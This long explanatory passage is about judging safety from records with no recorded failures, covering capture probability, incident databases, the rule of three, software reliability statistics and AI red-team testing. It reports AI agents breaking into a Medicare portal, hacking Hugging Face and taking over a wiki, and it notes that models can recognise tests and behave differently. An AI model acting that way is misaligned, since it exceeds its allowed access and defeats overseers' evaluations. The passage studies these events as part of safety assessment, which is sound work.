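Reporting rates differ too much between fields to apply the 94 percent figure for drugs elsewhere. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an estimate that 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the reporting systems of the US Federal Aviation Administration. Someone who applied the drug figure to bird strikes would multiply the recorded number by about 17, when the right multiplier is about 1.1. The difference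 is probably due partly to the evidence each event leaves. A bird can dent an aircraft that trained people inspect, whereas a drug reaction may look like the illness the drug was meant to treat. The aviation regulator also has many sources, and air traffic staff alone supplied 7 percent of its wildlife reports. A robot depot could resemble either case, so its owner has to measure the depot's reporting rate.

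### Three ways to estimate capture probability

In the most direct method, which produced the drug figures, an auditor searches intensively in a random sample of places or periods and then checks how many of the incidents found were already in the ordinary record.

Even at the higher rate, the fleet would have caused only about five injuries in its million hours, too few to estimate a percentage. The company could instead audit something more common, such as robots touching pedestrians. Suppose auditors watch camera footage from a random sample of robots and find 40 such contacts, of which the depots had logged 4. The estimated capture probability is 10 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 3 to 24 percent. Depots may well record injuries more reliably than harmless bumps, so the company could argue for a higher figure for injuries, but the hospital studies of serious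 drug reactions are a reason to ask for evidence.

A second method is to plant test incidents. The company could have people telephone 50 depots with invented but realistic accounts of an injury, without warning the staff, and count how many appear in the next set of returns. Each invented injury is what scientists call a positive control, a case known to contain the thing a test is supposed to find. The great advantage of this method is that it works even when there have been no real incidents. The company must keep a list of the invented injuries so that it can remove them from the returns afterwards.

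A planted incident tests only the stages after the point where it enters. If 25 of the 50 planted calls appear in the returns, half of the telephoned complaints get through. The test doesn't measure how many injured people would find the right number to call. Li Gordon-Washington needed about ten calls to report a bump in Philadelphia. If only one injured person in five would reach the depot, the capture probability for the whole route is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 percent.

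The third method, capture-recapture, uses two overlapping lists. Ecologists developed it for counting animals, and epidemiologists use it to count infections; *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025) cites work of both kinds. The basic formula is:

estimated total = number on list A × number on list B ÷ number on both

Suppose robot companies in a large city have logged 80 injuries, the city's hospitals have recorded 120, and 50 injuries are on both lists. The companies logged 50 of the hospitals' 120, or about 42 percent. If they also logged 42 percent of the injuries that the hospitals didn't record, their 80 injuries are 42 percent of the total, and the total is 80 × 120 ÷ 50, or 192. The two lists contain 150 different injuries, so about 42 injuries are on neither.

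The formula assumes that the lists cover the same place and period, that someone can match the entries correctly, and that the lists are independent, meaning that an injury on one list is no more or less likely than any other to be on the other. The last assumption often fails, because a serious injury is more likely to reach every list. Here is how the same numbers could have arisen:

| Injuries | True number | In company logs | In hospital records | In both | Estimated total |
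|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 100 | 60 | 80 | 48 | 100 |
| Minor | 400 | 20 | 40 | 2 | 400 |
| All together | 500 | 80 | 120 | 50 | 192 |

Within each group the lists are independent, and the formula gives the right answer. Pooling the groups makes it miss more than 300 injuries, so the companies' logs appear to contain 42 percent of the injuries when they contain 16 percent. The same thing happens when one list supplies entries to the other, for example if hospitals notify the companies.

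Dependence can also make the estimate too high. If people who have been to hospital don't bother to telephone the company, the lists will overlap less than independent lists would. Two lists alone can't show which kind of dependence is present, because that would require knowing how many injuries are on neither list. The usual precautions are to estimate serious and minor incidents separately and to find more lists. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) does both. It divides fatal incidents into groups, identifies which of several reporting systems recorded each one, and estimates how many incidents and deaths in each group no system recorded.

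Capture-recapture relies on matching incidents between lists, so it can't be used on injuries in a fleet with no recorded injuries, because two empty lists give an estimate of zero divided by zero. A company with such a fleet has to plant test incidents, study a more common event, or use lists from similar fleets that have had injuries.

### Who records AI incidents

Most public records of AI incidents start from the news. In the AI Incident Database, volunteers submit articles and human editors decide what to include. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, it had 1,460 incidents, and 123 named people had sent in 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, mostly about events they had happened to read about. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models to sort clusters of articles from a news service. It had 9,218 incidents, plus 5,312 "hazards" that could plausibly have led to an incident.

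Capture-recapture would give a poor estimate from these two lists, even though they cover the same sort of event, because both depend on journalists. An incident that made headlines is likely to be on both lists and an unreported one is on neither, so the overlap would be too large and the estimated total too low. The monitor also groups articles over a four-day window, so it may count the same event again when a newspaper returns to it a month later.

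Mengesha and colleagues show how much the databases can miss. They tried to count the American conversations about suicide or self-harm in which a chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. The monitor had 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles. Using surveys, usage figures and OpenAI's published data, they separately estimated about 4 million such conversations. That estimate is rough, since it assumes that every chatbot performs like ChatGPT, but it would have to be thousands of times too high for the database count to be reasonable. Hardly anyone reports a bad answer in a private conversation unless a death or a lawsuit follows.

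The companies that build and use the systems could fill some of these gaps, but they seldom do so in public. The AI Incident Database began tagging official responses from developers and deployers in 2023. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that only 5.8 percent of new entries since then had such a response.

The law mostly doesn't require companies to report incidents. Mengesha and colleagues surveyed reporting duties as of May 2026 and called them narrow and fragmented. The European Union's AI Act has one duty for companies that provide or deploy "high-risk" systems and another for those that provide the general-purpose models with the widest potential for harm. The reports go to different authorities, and nobody has to combine or publish them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies to a few developers and covers catastrophic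 harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model, again without public disclosure. A similar New York law takes effect in 2027. Mengesha and colleagues found no AI-specific reporting duty anywhere else, although Wei and Heim also count China's 2023 rules, which require generative AI providers to report illegal content to the government.

When a developer says it has reported no serious incidents to any regulator, the reviewer should ask which incidents it would have had to report. In many countries, developers of many products don't have to report any.

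US company filings can be used to check whether companies report AI incidents. Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can be liable for misstatements. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, November 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents from public databases with the filings that the companies involved made before and after each incident. In half of the cases, the filings never mentioned that type of risk. The companies reported only 33 of the incidents, or 1.7 percent.

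Filings mentioned the relevant risk for 67 percent of system failures, such as crashes and security flaws, but for only 2 percent of harms to society, such as disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a harm gets into the filings when someone can make the company pay for it. People can sue over a loss of privacy, but generally not over the public becoming worse informed.

These omissions are not necessarily illegal, because the filings exist to inform investors. A company can also warn in a filing that its driver-assistance system might cause accidents without disclosing whether it has. The comparison works like an intensive audit, with the news databases as the more thorough search, and it shows that a company's filings are close to useless as a record of its incidents. The audit still misses any incident that neither the company nor the press disclosed.

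### Incidents that arrive late

An incident can pass every stage and still arrive too late for the safety case. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent that researchers had asked to study medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public files, though the government says it has no evidence that the agent saw personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline from emails and text messages that the government later released to parliament:

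| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date OpenAI's security team has documented the breach, after a review of past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address meant for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Government staff first see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived | 84 |
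| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces the breach | 97 |

Detecting the breach took up to 54 of the 83 days before the email, and disclosing it took at least 29. The Australian government had not itself noticed the breach, and according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), an inquiry will look at why. If an official had listed all known break-ins by AI agents on 31 August, the list would have been empty. Even after the announcement, the date of the breach was unclear. AsiaOne reported that Albanese put it on 18 July, while Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reported that he had said June.

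Two other OpenAI incidents from the same year involved delays at different stages. When one of the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models, OpenAI didn't detect the break-in until well after the threat was contained and someone had alerted the FBI, according to unnamed sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. In the other case, a swarm of agents took over a German wiki site. Nolan (2026), writing in Fortune, reports that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had published the story, and that unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. If they are right, the company had detected the incident but delayed disclosing it.

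Reporting delays reduce the exposure that a clean record covers. Suppose the fleet's million hours were spread evenly over a year, the depots filed their returns on the last day, and news of an injury took three months to reach a depot. The returns could then include only injuries from the first nine months, so the clean record would cover 750,000 hours. To avoid counting hours from which no report could yet have arrived, the company can leave out the last three months or wait three months before closing the record.

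A reviewer can estimate the reporting delay by comparing the date of each past incident with the date it was recorded. The average will tend to be too short, because the slowest reports of recent incidents haven't arrived yet.

### Why more reports can be good news

A company that repairs its reporting will usually see its numbers get worse. The expected number of recorded incidents is a product of three things:

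recorded incidents = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × capture probability

Imagine a larger robot fleet that runs for ten million hours a year. In the first year, the robots cause 5 injuries per million hours and the company records one in ten, so there are 50 injuries and 5 log entries. The company then improves the robots' brakes and prints a telephone number on every robot. In the second year, the robots cause 3 injuries per million hours and the company records half of them, so there are 30 injuries and 15 log entries. The number of log entries has tripled even though injuries have fallen by 40 percent.

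Comparisons between places have the same problem. *Global epidemiology of vaccine-associated intussusception in children and adolescents, 1968 to 2024* counted 8,288 reports from the Americas and 56 from Africa of a bowel obstruction that can follow vaccination. The study suggests weak reporting systems as an explanation for the low African figure, so the difference in reports is not good evidence that the vaccines are about 150 times as dangerous in the Americas.

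For AI, growth in use makes raw counts even harder to interpret. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that bad chatbot responses related to self-harm rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while the number of relevant conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million. The proportion that went badly therefore fell from about 60 to 33 percent. The data are too uncertain to confirm this pattern. After allowing for likely errors, Mengesha and colleagues gave only 59 percent weight to the conclusion that exposure was growing while the harm rate fell.

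For a broader comparison, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insurance for AI agents, combines news reports, lawsuits and companies' own enforcement figures into an incident index. It combines user numbers, computing volume and business spending into a usage index. Between 2023 and 2025 the incident index grew 3.8-fold and the usage index 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent.

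Changes in reporting could distort this result in either direction. Trout and colleagues note that press attention to AI leads to more reported incidents, and that a company that spends more on detecting abuse will find more of it. Both would make the systems look worse than they are. Journalists may also lose interest in failures as they become routine, and Trout and colleagues suspect that this growing under-reporting is the larger effect in the news-based data. Under-reporting could explain the whole decline only if the capture probability across all the sources had fallen to about a fifth of its 2023 level. That seems like a large drop for two years, but nobody has measured the actual change.

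Mengesha and colleagues recommend looking at trends because a steady bias cancels out when one year is compared with the next. If a company recorded 10 percent of injuries in both years, a doubling of recorded injuries would mean that actual injuries had doubled. The comparison fails when the company changes its reporting form, opens a telephone line or gets into the newspapers, so a reviewer needs the dates of such events as well as the counts.

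The mix of minor and serious incidents can also help show whether a rise in reports reflects more harm or just more reporting. A new telephone line will mostly add bumps and bruises that previously went unreported. It should add few deaths, because people were already reporting most of those. If deaths and hospital admissions rise along with minor complaints, and exposure hasn't grown to match, the robots have probably become more dangerous.

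How a regulator responds to incident reports affects what people report to it later. Wei and Heim warn that voluntary reporting to a regulator won't work if people expect to be fined for what they report, and they suggest separate systems for learning from incidents and holding companies to account. The same applies inside a company. If depot managers lose their bonuses when recorded injuries go up, the easiest way to keep the bonuses is to stop recording injuries.

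## Calculating what a record with no failures shows

A reviewer can calculate how high the injury rate could plausibly be from a record with no injuries, given the exposure it covers and the share of injuries it would capture. The arithmetic is short, but the assumptions behind it are harder to justify. Some failure rates are also so low that no feasible amount of testing could confirm them.

### The rule of three

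Suppose a system has come through *n* independent trials without a failure, and its true probability of failure in each trial is *p*. The chance of such a record is (1 − p)^n. A high *p* makes a clean record improbable, so we can look for the value of *p* at which its chance drops to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

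p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, and 3/*n* is the 95 percent upper bound on *p*. If *p* were any higher, at least 95 percent of series of *n* trials would contain a failure. For a 99 percent bound, the 0.05 becomes 0.01 and the 3 becomes 4.6.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom claimed to have had no deaths or even no complications in their keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can't rule out a 3 percent risk, because a surgeon with that risk would have the same record about one time in twenty. Eypasch and colleagues give the rule for more than 30 trials. The rule gives 10 percent at 30 trials, where the exact bound is 9.5 percent, and 30 percent at 10 trials, where the exact bound is 26 percent, so it errs toward caution.

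For operating hours, suppose failures happen independently at a constant rate *r*. The chance of none in *T* hours is e^(−rT), which equals 5 percent when r = 3/T. If the record captures only a share *c* of the failures, then recorded failures happen at the rate c × r, and the bound becomes:

upper bound on r = 3 ÷ (c × T)

The 80 depots that filed returns had no recorded injuries in 1,000,000 hours, which gives these bounds:

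| Share of injuries recorded | 95% upper bound, injuries per million hours |
|---|---|
| All | 3 |
| Half | 6 |
| One in ten | 30 |
| None | No bound |

If reporting delays reduce the useful exposure to 750,000 hours, the bound that assumes full recording rises from 3 to 4. None of these figures covers the 20 depots that filed nothing.

The capture probability is uncertain. In the invented audit of camera footage, the estimate was 10 percent, with an interval from about 3 to 24 percent. A cautious reviewer who used 3 percent in the formula would get a bound of 100 injuries per million hours. That is more pessimistic than a 95 percent bound should be, because it assumes that the audit and the returns both gave unusually misleading results. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, warn that pessimism compounds in this way whenever people combine several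 upper bounds.

### What a 95 percent bound does not mean

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, distinguish two meanings of "95 percent confidence". In the classical meaning, software worse than the bound would have at most a 5 percent chance of passing all the tests. In the Bayesian meaning, there is a 95 percent probability that the software is better than the bound, given the tests and what the assessor believed beforehand. The calculation for the fleet gives confidence only in the classical sense, so it doesn't show a 95 percent chance that the fleet injures at most 3 people per million hours.

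The two can differ greatly. Suppose 99 in every 100 fleets of this kind injure 5 people per million hours and the remaining one injures 0.5. With full recording, a million hours without an injury favour the safer rate by 90 to 1, as calculated earlier. The odds that this fleet is dangerous therefore fall from 99:1 to 99:90, which is a probability of 52 percent. The rule of three still gives an upper bound of 3 injuries per million hours, but the fleet's true rate is more likely than not to be 5.

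The bound is also a poor estimate of the rate. Quigley and colleagues describe a hospital that moved 100 low-risk heart patients to ordinary beds without monitors and had no cardiac arrests. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 percent, though the true risk is probably much closer to zero. They propose 2/(5n) as a single best guess, which is 0.4 percent here.

A best guess can also mislead. In another example from Quigley and colleagues, a hospital had two complications in about 500 insertions of feeding tubes. It then had a radiologist check every X-ray, and the next 125 insertions had no complications. The formula puts the new risk at 0.32 percent, down from 0.4 percent, which Quigley and colleagues take to suggest that the check reduced the risk. But even if the risk had stayed at 0.4 percent, the chance of no complications in 125 insertions would have been 61 percent, so the hospital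 has learned very little about whether the check helps.

The bound also doesn't mean the next million hours will be free of injuries. A fleet with a true rate of 3 injuries per million hours would injure three people in that time, on average, and would have only a 5 percent chance of injuring nobody.

### Operating history and "proven in use"

Companies often want to reuse software in a safety system on the grounds that it has run for years without trouble. Engineers call this argument "proven in use". The main rules for it come from IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems that contain electronics or software. The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a maximum rate of dangerous failures. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the failure-free hours needed to support each rate. The last column converts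 the 95 percent figures into years for a single machine.

| Level | Maximum failures per hour | Hours for 95% confidence | Hours for 99% confidence | Years for one machine (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 34 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 340 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 46 million | 3,400 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 460 million | 34,000 |

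*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a similar table from Annex D of the standard. This table generally requires ten times as many hours as Ladkin and Littlewood's, because it uses the strict end of each level's range and they use the lenient end. In this copy, SIL 1 requires 460,000 hours for 99 percent confidence but 3 million for 95 percent. That must be a mistake, since more confidence always requires more hours.

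Developers like to put their hours into such a table and read off a level. Ladkin and Littlewood say that this "generally won't work", because the mathematics is valid only under strict conditions:

- **A suitable random process.** The chance of failure must stay constant, and each run must be independent of earlier ones. Software that returns to the same starting state after every use can meet this condition, as many protection systems in nuclear plants do.
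- **Perfect failure detection.** Someone must have noticed and recorded every failure, including any that another failure masked.
- **The same distribution of inputs.** The software must meet the same situations in future as in the past, and in the same proportions.
- **No hidden influences.** The result must not have depended on some feature of the surroundings that nobody noticed.

If the capture probability is known, a reviewer can relax the condition about detection by dividing by that probability, as above. There is no such correction for a change in inputs. For example, some critical software has a maintenance mode, switched on by a particular combination of inputs, in which it stops doing its normal job. The operating history will usually omit this mode because it seems irrelevant. If that combination occasionally occurs in the new application, the software will occasionally fail,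 even though all the other inputs match the history.

Even a program's developers can be unaware of something that affects it. The developers of one moderately critical program assured its assessors that it did not depend on satellite navigation signals, which they had deliberately avoided using. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

### The sensor whose logger failed

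Ladkin (2013), in *Assessing Critical SW as “Proven in Use”*, gives an invented example in which a good record fails to meet several of these conditions at once. A company sells temperature sensors to industrial plants. A hundred of these sensors have run the current software for up to a year, for a total of more than half a million hours, without a dangerous failure. A new customer needs a SIL 1 sensor, and the record is long enough. The company has had to use newer supporting chips because the manufacturer discontinued the old ones, but it has checked carefully that they respond to the software's instructions in the same way.

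In the old plants, the air was normally at about 100°C. When something went wrong and it occasionally reached 500°C, the operators shut the plant down, which also restarted the sensor's software. In the new customer's plant, such heat is normal for a few hours every day. The new chips tolerate it less well and sometimes report four errors at once. The software has space to log four simultaneous errors twice. The third time, the log overflows and the program crashes. The sensor now fails dangerously about once every two weeks, roughly 300 times as often as SIL 1 allows.

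The flaw had been in the software throughout the half million hours, but the shutdowns had always come before the third set of errors. The assessor had accepted the old plants as "sufficiently similar", which was all the standard required. The company had also never asked whether a logger can record its own crash. Its logs might capture every other kind of failure and still have a capture probability near zero for this one.

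The company fixes the fault, which creates a new version of the software with no operating history. It collects another half million hours without a failure, this time in hot plants. Then a customer asks for a SIL 2 sensor, which needs 3 million failure-free hours for 95 percent confidence. Collecting those would take the company a few more years, so the customer buys from a competitor that keeps far fewer logs. The competitor has followed the standard's recommended development procedures, so it can claim SIL 2 under the standard without any statistical evidence.

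Ladkin's paper gives a confidence level of 90 percent for 300,000 hours and 95 percent for 460,000, but the correct levels are 95 and 99 percent, as in the 2015 guide. For 90 percent, 230,000 hours would be enough.

Daniels and Tudor think that engineers should stop using such statistics for software altogether. A program that counts its own runs might work 65,535 times and fail on the next run because the counter overflows. A program that mishandles leap days could start on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without a failure, and break on 29 February 2020. They also point out that running a million copies for an hour each doesn't show that any of them would last two hours. The aviation software standard DO-178C says that the available methods did not give results that people could have confidence in.

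All of these examples break conditions that Ladkin and Littlewood already require, so the two sides disagree less about the mathematics than about whether anyone can establish those conditions in practice. Daniels and Tudor have a good point, because people who don't know about a leap-day fault also don't know that their history lacks the day that would trigger it. For complicated software such as an operating system, even Ladkin and Littlewood can't see how anyone could show that future inputs will match past ones. But some differences are easy to find. If the robot fleet ran all of its million hours between April and September, its clean record is no evidence about how the robots handle ice.

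The next edition of this part of the standard may soon change the rules. According to Genorma's *IEC 61508-7 ED3*, it revises Annex D with new explanations and examples of "proven in use". Voting on it closed on 13 November 2026.

### Failure rates that are too low to test

Even if all the conditions hold, some claims need more hours than anyone can collect. Regulators expect catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that none will happen in the working life of all airliners of one type. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) puts this at about one failure in a billion hours. The rule of three would require 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft.

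In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to see one failure. If a system has a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, it fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Testing a single copy would take about 1.1 million years to produce a failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut that to 114 years, but budgets rarely allow more than ten.

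They also considered whether a developer could find and fix faults one by one and extrapolate from the improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent to 0.08 percent over six recorded stages. If the trend continued, the developer would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. The later faults take so long to find because they rarely cause a failure.

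Systems that act rarely but are quick to test are an exception. Butler and Finelli put the expected test time at 1.3 years for a system that handles one input a day in service but ten a second in testing. The exception doesn't cover flight control systems, which handle ten or more inputs a second in normal use.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached much the same conclusion as the NASA researchers. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but that the main doubt was now about the test itself, for example whether the program that checks the answers can be trusted. They also corrected readers who thought they had proposed a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system, the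 other evidence and how much testing is feasible.

Another way to see the problem is to ask what a clean record predicts. If you start with no information, and treat every failure rate as equally plausible, the chance of another *m* hours without a failure after *n* clean ones is:

n ÷ (n + m)

When *m* equals *n*, this probability is one half. Bloomfield and Rushby use this result to explain why testing alone can't justify flying an airliner. After a million hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another million without one is 50 percent. The chance is 91 percent for the next 100,000 hours, but only 9 percent for the next ten million.

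### Using what was known beforehand

Airliners are much safer than testing alone could have shown, so the people who certify them must also rely on other information. Bayesian methods represent this information as a prior, a probability distribution describing what someone believed before seeing the record.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, by Winkler, Smith and Fryback, uses the example of a new contrast agent, a substance that doctors inject to make X-ray images clearer. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 0.15 percent of patients. None of the first 167 patients to receive the new one has such a reaction, so the rule of three gives an upper bound on the risk of 1.8 percent, twelve times the old risk. Few doctors would take seriously the possibility that a similar product is that much more dangerous.

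Winkler and colleagues show that when there have been no events, statisticians can't stay neutral by choosing a prior that contains as little information as possible. A prior that treats all risks from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely again gives a bound of 1.8 percent, but other supposedly neutral priors give bounds as close to zero as you like. Winkler and colleagues recommend an informative prior instead. In their example, a doctor expects the new agent to be about as risky as the old one and is 95 percent sure that its risk is below 0.75 percent. After 167 patients without a reaction, the 95 percent bound is 0.11 percent and the average estimate is 0.022 percent.

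The estimated risk has fallen to a seventh of its starting value, a surprisingly large change given that an agent with the old risk would have had a 78 percent chance of producing the same record. The drop comes from the curve that Winkler and colleagues fitted to the doctor's two opinions. That curve gives a better than even chance that the risk is below one in 100 million, which the doctor never claimed. With so little data, the shape of the prior can affect the estimate more than the patient data does, so a reviewer should check what a prior implies beyond the opinions used to build it.

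Choosing a high figure to be on the safe side can also backfire. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme that had already tested about 13,000 babies. The rule of three gives a false-positive rate of at most 3 in 13,000. At that rate, and given that the disorder affects one baby in 250,000, Casey had about a 2 percent chance of having it. With a best estimate of the false-positive rate, the chance was about 5 percent, so the cautious figure made the illness look less likely. Winkler and colleagues therefore prefer to report the whole range of uncertainty and leave caution to the final decision.

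### Conservative Bayesian inference

Safety assessors rarely have enough evidence to justify a complete prior, but they can often defend one or two statements, such as "we are 95 percent confident that this software has no critical faults". Conservative Bayesian inference requires only those statements. It uses whichever prior consistent with them gives the least favourable answer.

Suppose an assessor has some confidence that a system is free of critical faults, and can say nothing about how often it would fail if it isn't. After *n* hours without a failure, the least favourable answers are:

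| Confidence beforehand that there are no critical faults | Chance of another n hours without failure | Chance of another 10n hours without failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | At least 83% | At least 60% |
| 95% | At least 98.7% | At least 96.4% |

With no prior information, the formula in the previous part gave 50 and 9 percent. This is the basis for Bloomfield and Rushby's statement that, with 95 percent prior confidence, *n* clean hours make another 10*n* likely. But the assessor was already 95 percent confident that the system would never fail critically, so the clean record added only 1.4 percentage points to the last figure. Nearly all the assurance comes from the engineering work behind the original 95 percent, and a reviewer should examine that work at least as closely as the test hours.

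The clean record is more useful over short periods, because it makes frequent failures unlikely. On its first day, a new type of aircraft needs only enough evidence to cover a few aircraft over a few months, not its whole working life. The experience from those flights then supports the next, longer period. Bloomfield and Rushby say that about 10,000 hours of testing might be enough to start this process.

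Nobody would expect a delivery robot to be free of faults, but a reviewer can use a target rate instead. Suppose the reviewer is 70 percent confident that the fleet injures at most 0.5 people per million hours, and wants to know whether the rate is below 3. The least favourable prior puts the 70 percent at exactly 0.5 and the other 30 percent just above 3. A million clean hours have a 61 percent chance at the lower rate and a 5 percent chance at the higher one. The confidence that the rate is below 3 is then:

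(0.7 × 0.61) ÷ (0.7 × 0.61 + 0.3 × 0.05) = 97 percent

If the depots record one injury in ten, the two chances become 95 and 74 percent, and confidence rises only from 70 to 75 percent.

### When the tests are not independent

These calculations all assume that trials are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2024) examines what happens when an assessor doubts this. Failures can cluster, for example when a self-driving car enters a stretch of road that it handles badly. Successes can also cluster, because the test cases all happen to be easy or the checking program misses failures. In the extreme case, the tests either all pass or all fail, so a million passes are hardly more informative than one.

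A very small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly weaken what an assessor can conclude from a record with no failures. In one example, software has passed 100,000 tests. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, they can be 99 percent confident that the software fails at most once in about 21,000 uses. If they allow a 0.35 percent chance that the results cluster, they can be 99 percent confident only that it fails at most once in 10 uses.

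More testing may not help. Suppose an assessor is 75 percent confident that the software fails at most once in 100,000 uses, and needs to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. The least favourable confidence in that claim changes as follows:

| Tests without failure | Confidence if tests are certainly independent | Confidence with a 0.35% chance of clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 88% | 88% |
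| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 98.7% |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.9% | 1% |

The last figure follows from the method's assumptions, although it looks absurd. The assessor has said only that the failure rate may be as good as one in 100,000, and the method assumes that it is no better. Software with that rate would fail about ten times in a million tests and have less than a 0.01 percent chance of passing them all, whereas a faulty checking program would easily mark them all as passed. After a million passes, a fault in the test is therefore the better explanation.

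An assessor could correctly object that a much lower failure rate would explain the results just as well, but someone has to argue for the lower rate. If the assessor can justify 75 percent confidence that the software has no faults, a million tests without a failure give 99.5 percent confidence in the claim. The alternative is to gather separate evidence that the test cases are realistic and that the checking program works. Stopping the tests early because the numbers look better at that point would make no sense.

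A few failures near the start can help because they show that the checking program can report a failure, as a positive control would, and the passes between them show that the results are not all the same. If a very long run of successes follows, a low failure rate becomes the best explanation, and confidence can eventually approach 100 percent. Salako and Zhao add, however, that each failure greatly increases the number of tests required, and consecutive failures increase it further. If the assessor began with too strong a suspicion that results cluster, no number of later successes will be enough.

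Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extended the method to assessors who can say how likely the failure rate is to fall in each of several ranges, and to records with any number of failures. They again assumed that tests are independent. For 99 percent confidence that software will handle its next 46 demands, a standard analysis that starts with all failure probabilities equally likely requires 4,602 demands without a failure. If the assessor can defend only a rough outline of that starting belief, the conservative method requires between about 39,000 and 47,000.

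In their model a failure always counts against the software. One failure roughly doubles the standard requirement, to 9,229 demands, and raises the conservative one to between about 52,000 and 63,000. These totals include the demands before the failure and are calculated on the assumption that repairing the fault did not make the software more reliable. If the assessor's starting beliefs are too vague, the claim can never be established after a single failure.

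The two results differ because a failure is evidence about both the software and the test. An assessor who is sure that the test would catch failures learns only that the software is worse than it seemed, while one who had begun to suspect that the test couldn't catch anything also learns that it can.

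## Reading an AI safety test that found nothing

Before releasing a language model, developers usually try to make it do something harmful. If they fail, the result is much like the record of a machine with no recorded failures, except that exposure is measured in test prompts instead of operating hours. The same calculations apply, with the added difficulty that a language model, unlike the brakes on a delivery robot, can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently because of it.

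### What a clean result is meant to support

What a test that found nothing suggests about a model depends on the kind of test. In a capability test, the developer gives the model a dangerous task, such as breaking into a practice computer system, and a low score suggests that the model can't do it. In red-teaming, people or programs try to get past the model's safeguards, and if nobody succeeds, the safeguards may be strong. In a propensity test, the developer gives the model a chance to misbehave, and a clean result suggests that it isn't inclined to.

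Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show how a capability test fits into a safety case. They use an "inability" argument, which is that the system can't do the harmful thing even without safeguards. The developer first lists ways the model could help an attacker, such as by helping a non-expert find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The list concentrates on the easiest attacks, because a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones. The developer then picks exercises to represent each attack, runs the model on them, and compares the results with a human standard, such as the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. Every step depends on a claim that could be false, for instance that the exercises resemble real attacks.

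Goemans and colleagues wrote that developers largely relied on inability arguments for the systems of the time. Developers can no longer do so for some dangers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the test report published with the model, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore has to base its safety argument about cyberattacks on safeguards and the model's behaviour. It still makes an inability argument about the most dangerous level of biological capability, because Astra scored below the threshold on all four current tests.

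Arguments from failed red-teaming have a different weakness, because outsiders may try much harder than the red team to cause harm with the model. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe as "naive" the argument that if we can't cause harm with the model, outsiders can't either. They suggest compensating by giving the red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a version of the system with looser ones.

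### How much 520 clean answers prove

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a clean result proves. AdvBench, a widely used public test, has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers, we can be 95 percent confident that its harmful-answer rate is below 0.57 percent, or about one in 174, by the exact version of the rule of three. Yet a model that gave harmful answers to one such prompt in 1,000 would have a 59 percent chance of passing.

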